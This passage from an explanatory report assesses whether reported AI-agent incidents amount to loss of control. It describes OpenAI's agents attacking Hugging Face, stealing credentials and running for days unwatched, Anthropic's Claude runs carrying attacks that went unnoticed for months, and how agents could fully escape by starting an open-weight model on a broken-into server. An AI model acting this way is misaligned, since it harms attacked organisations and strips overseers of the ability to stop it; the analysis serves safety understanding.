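The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by Bengio, uses the stricter definition of loss of control, in which regaining control is very costly or impossible. None of the incidents came close to meeting that definition. OpenAI's agents ran on the company's own computers throughout, so it could stop them by ending their runs. Hugging Face replaced its stolen credentials. Anthropic found no case in which Claude had copied itself to an outside system or deliberately tried to escape.

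For several days, however, OpenAI's agents were in practice outside anyone's control. Nobody at OpenAI was directing the attack or knew about it, and Hugging Face didn't know whose agents they were. The loss of control was temporary, partly because so many of the agents stopped on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't determine.

The incidents therefore give only limited support to the claim that people would stop a rogue system. Hugging Face detected its intruders and shut them out. But Anthropic's runs each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and the company discovered them weeks or months later, too late to stop the attacks. The January case went unnoticed until August.

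Full loss of control would require agents that could keep running after their developer found them. OpenAI's agents left behind accounts and credentials that later agents could use, but they did not leave a model that could run without the company. Agents in Palisade's tests had already broken into a machine and started an open-weight model on it. If OpenAI's agents had done the same on an outside server, ending their runs would not have stopped the model they started there.
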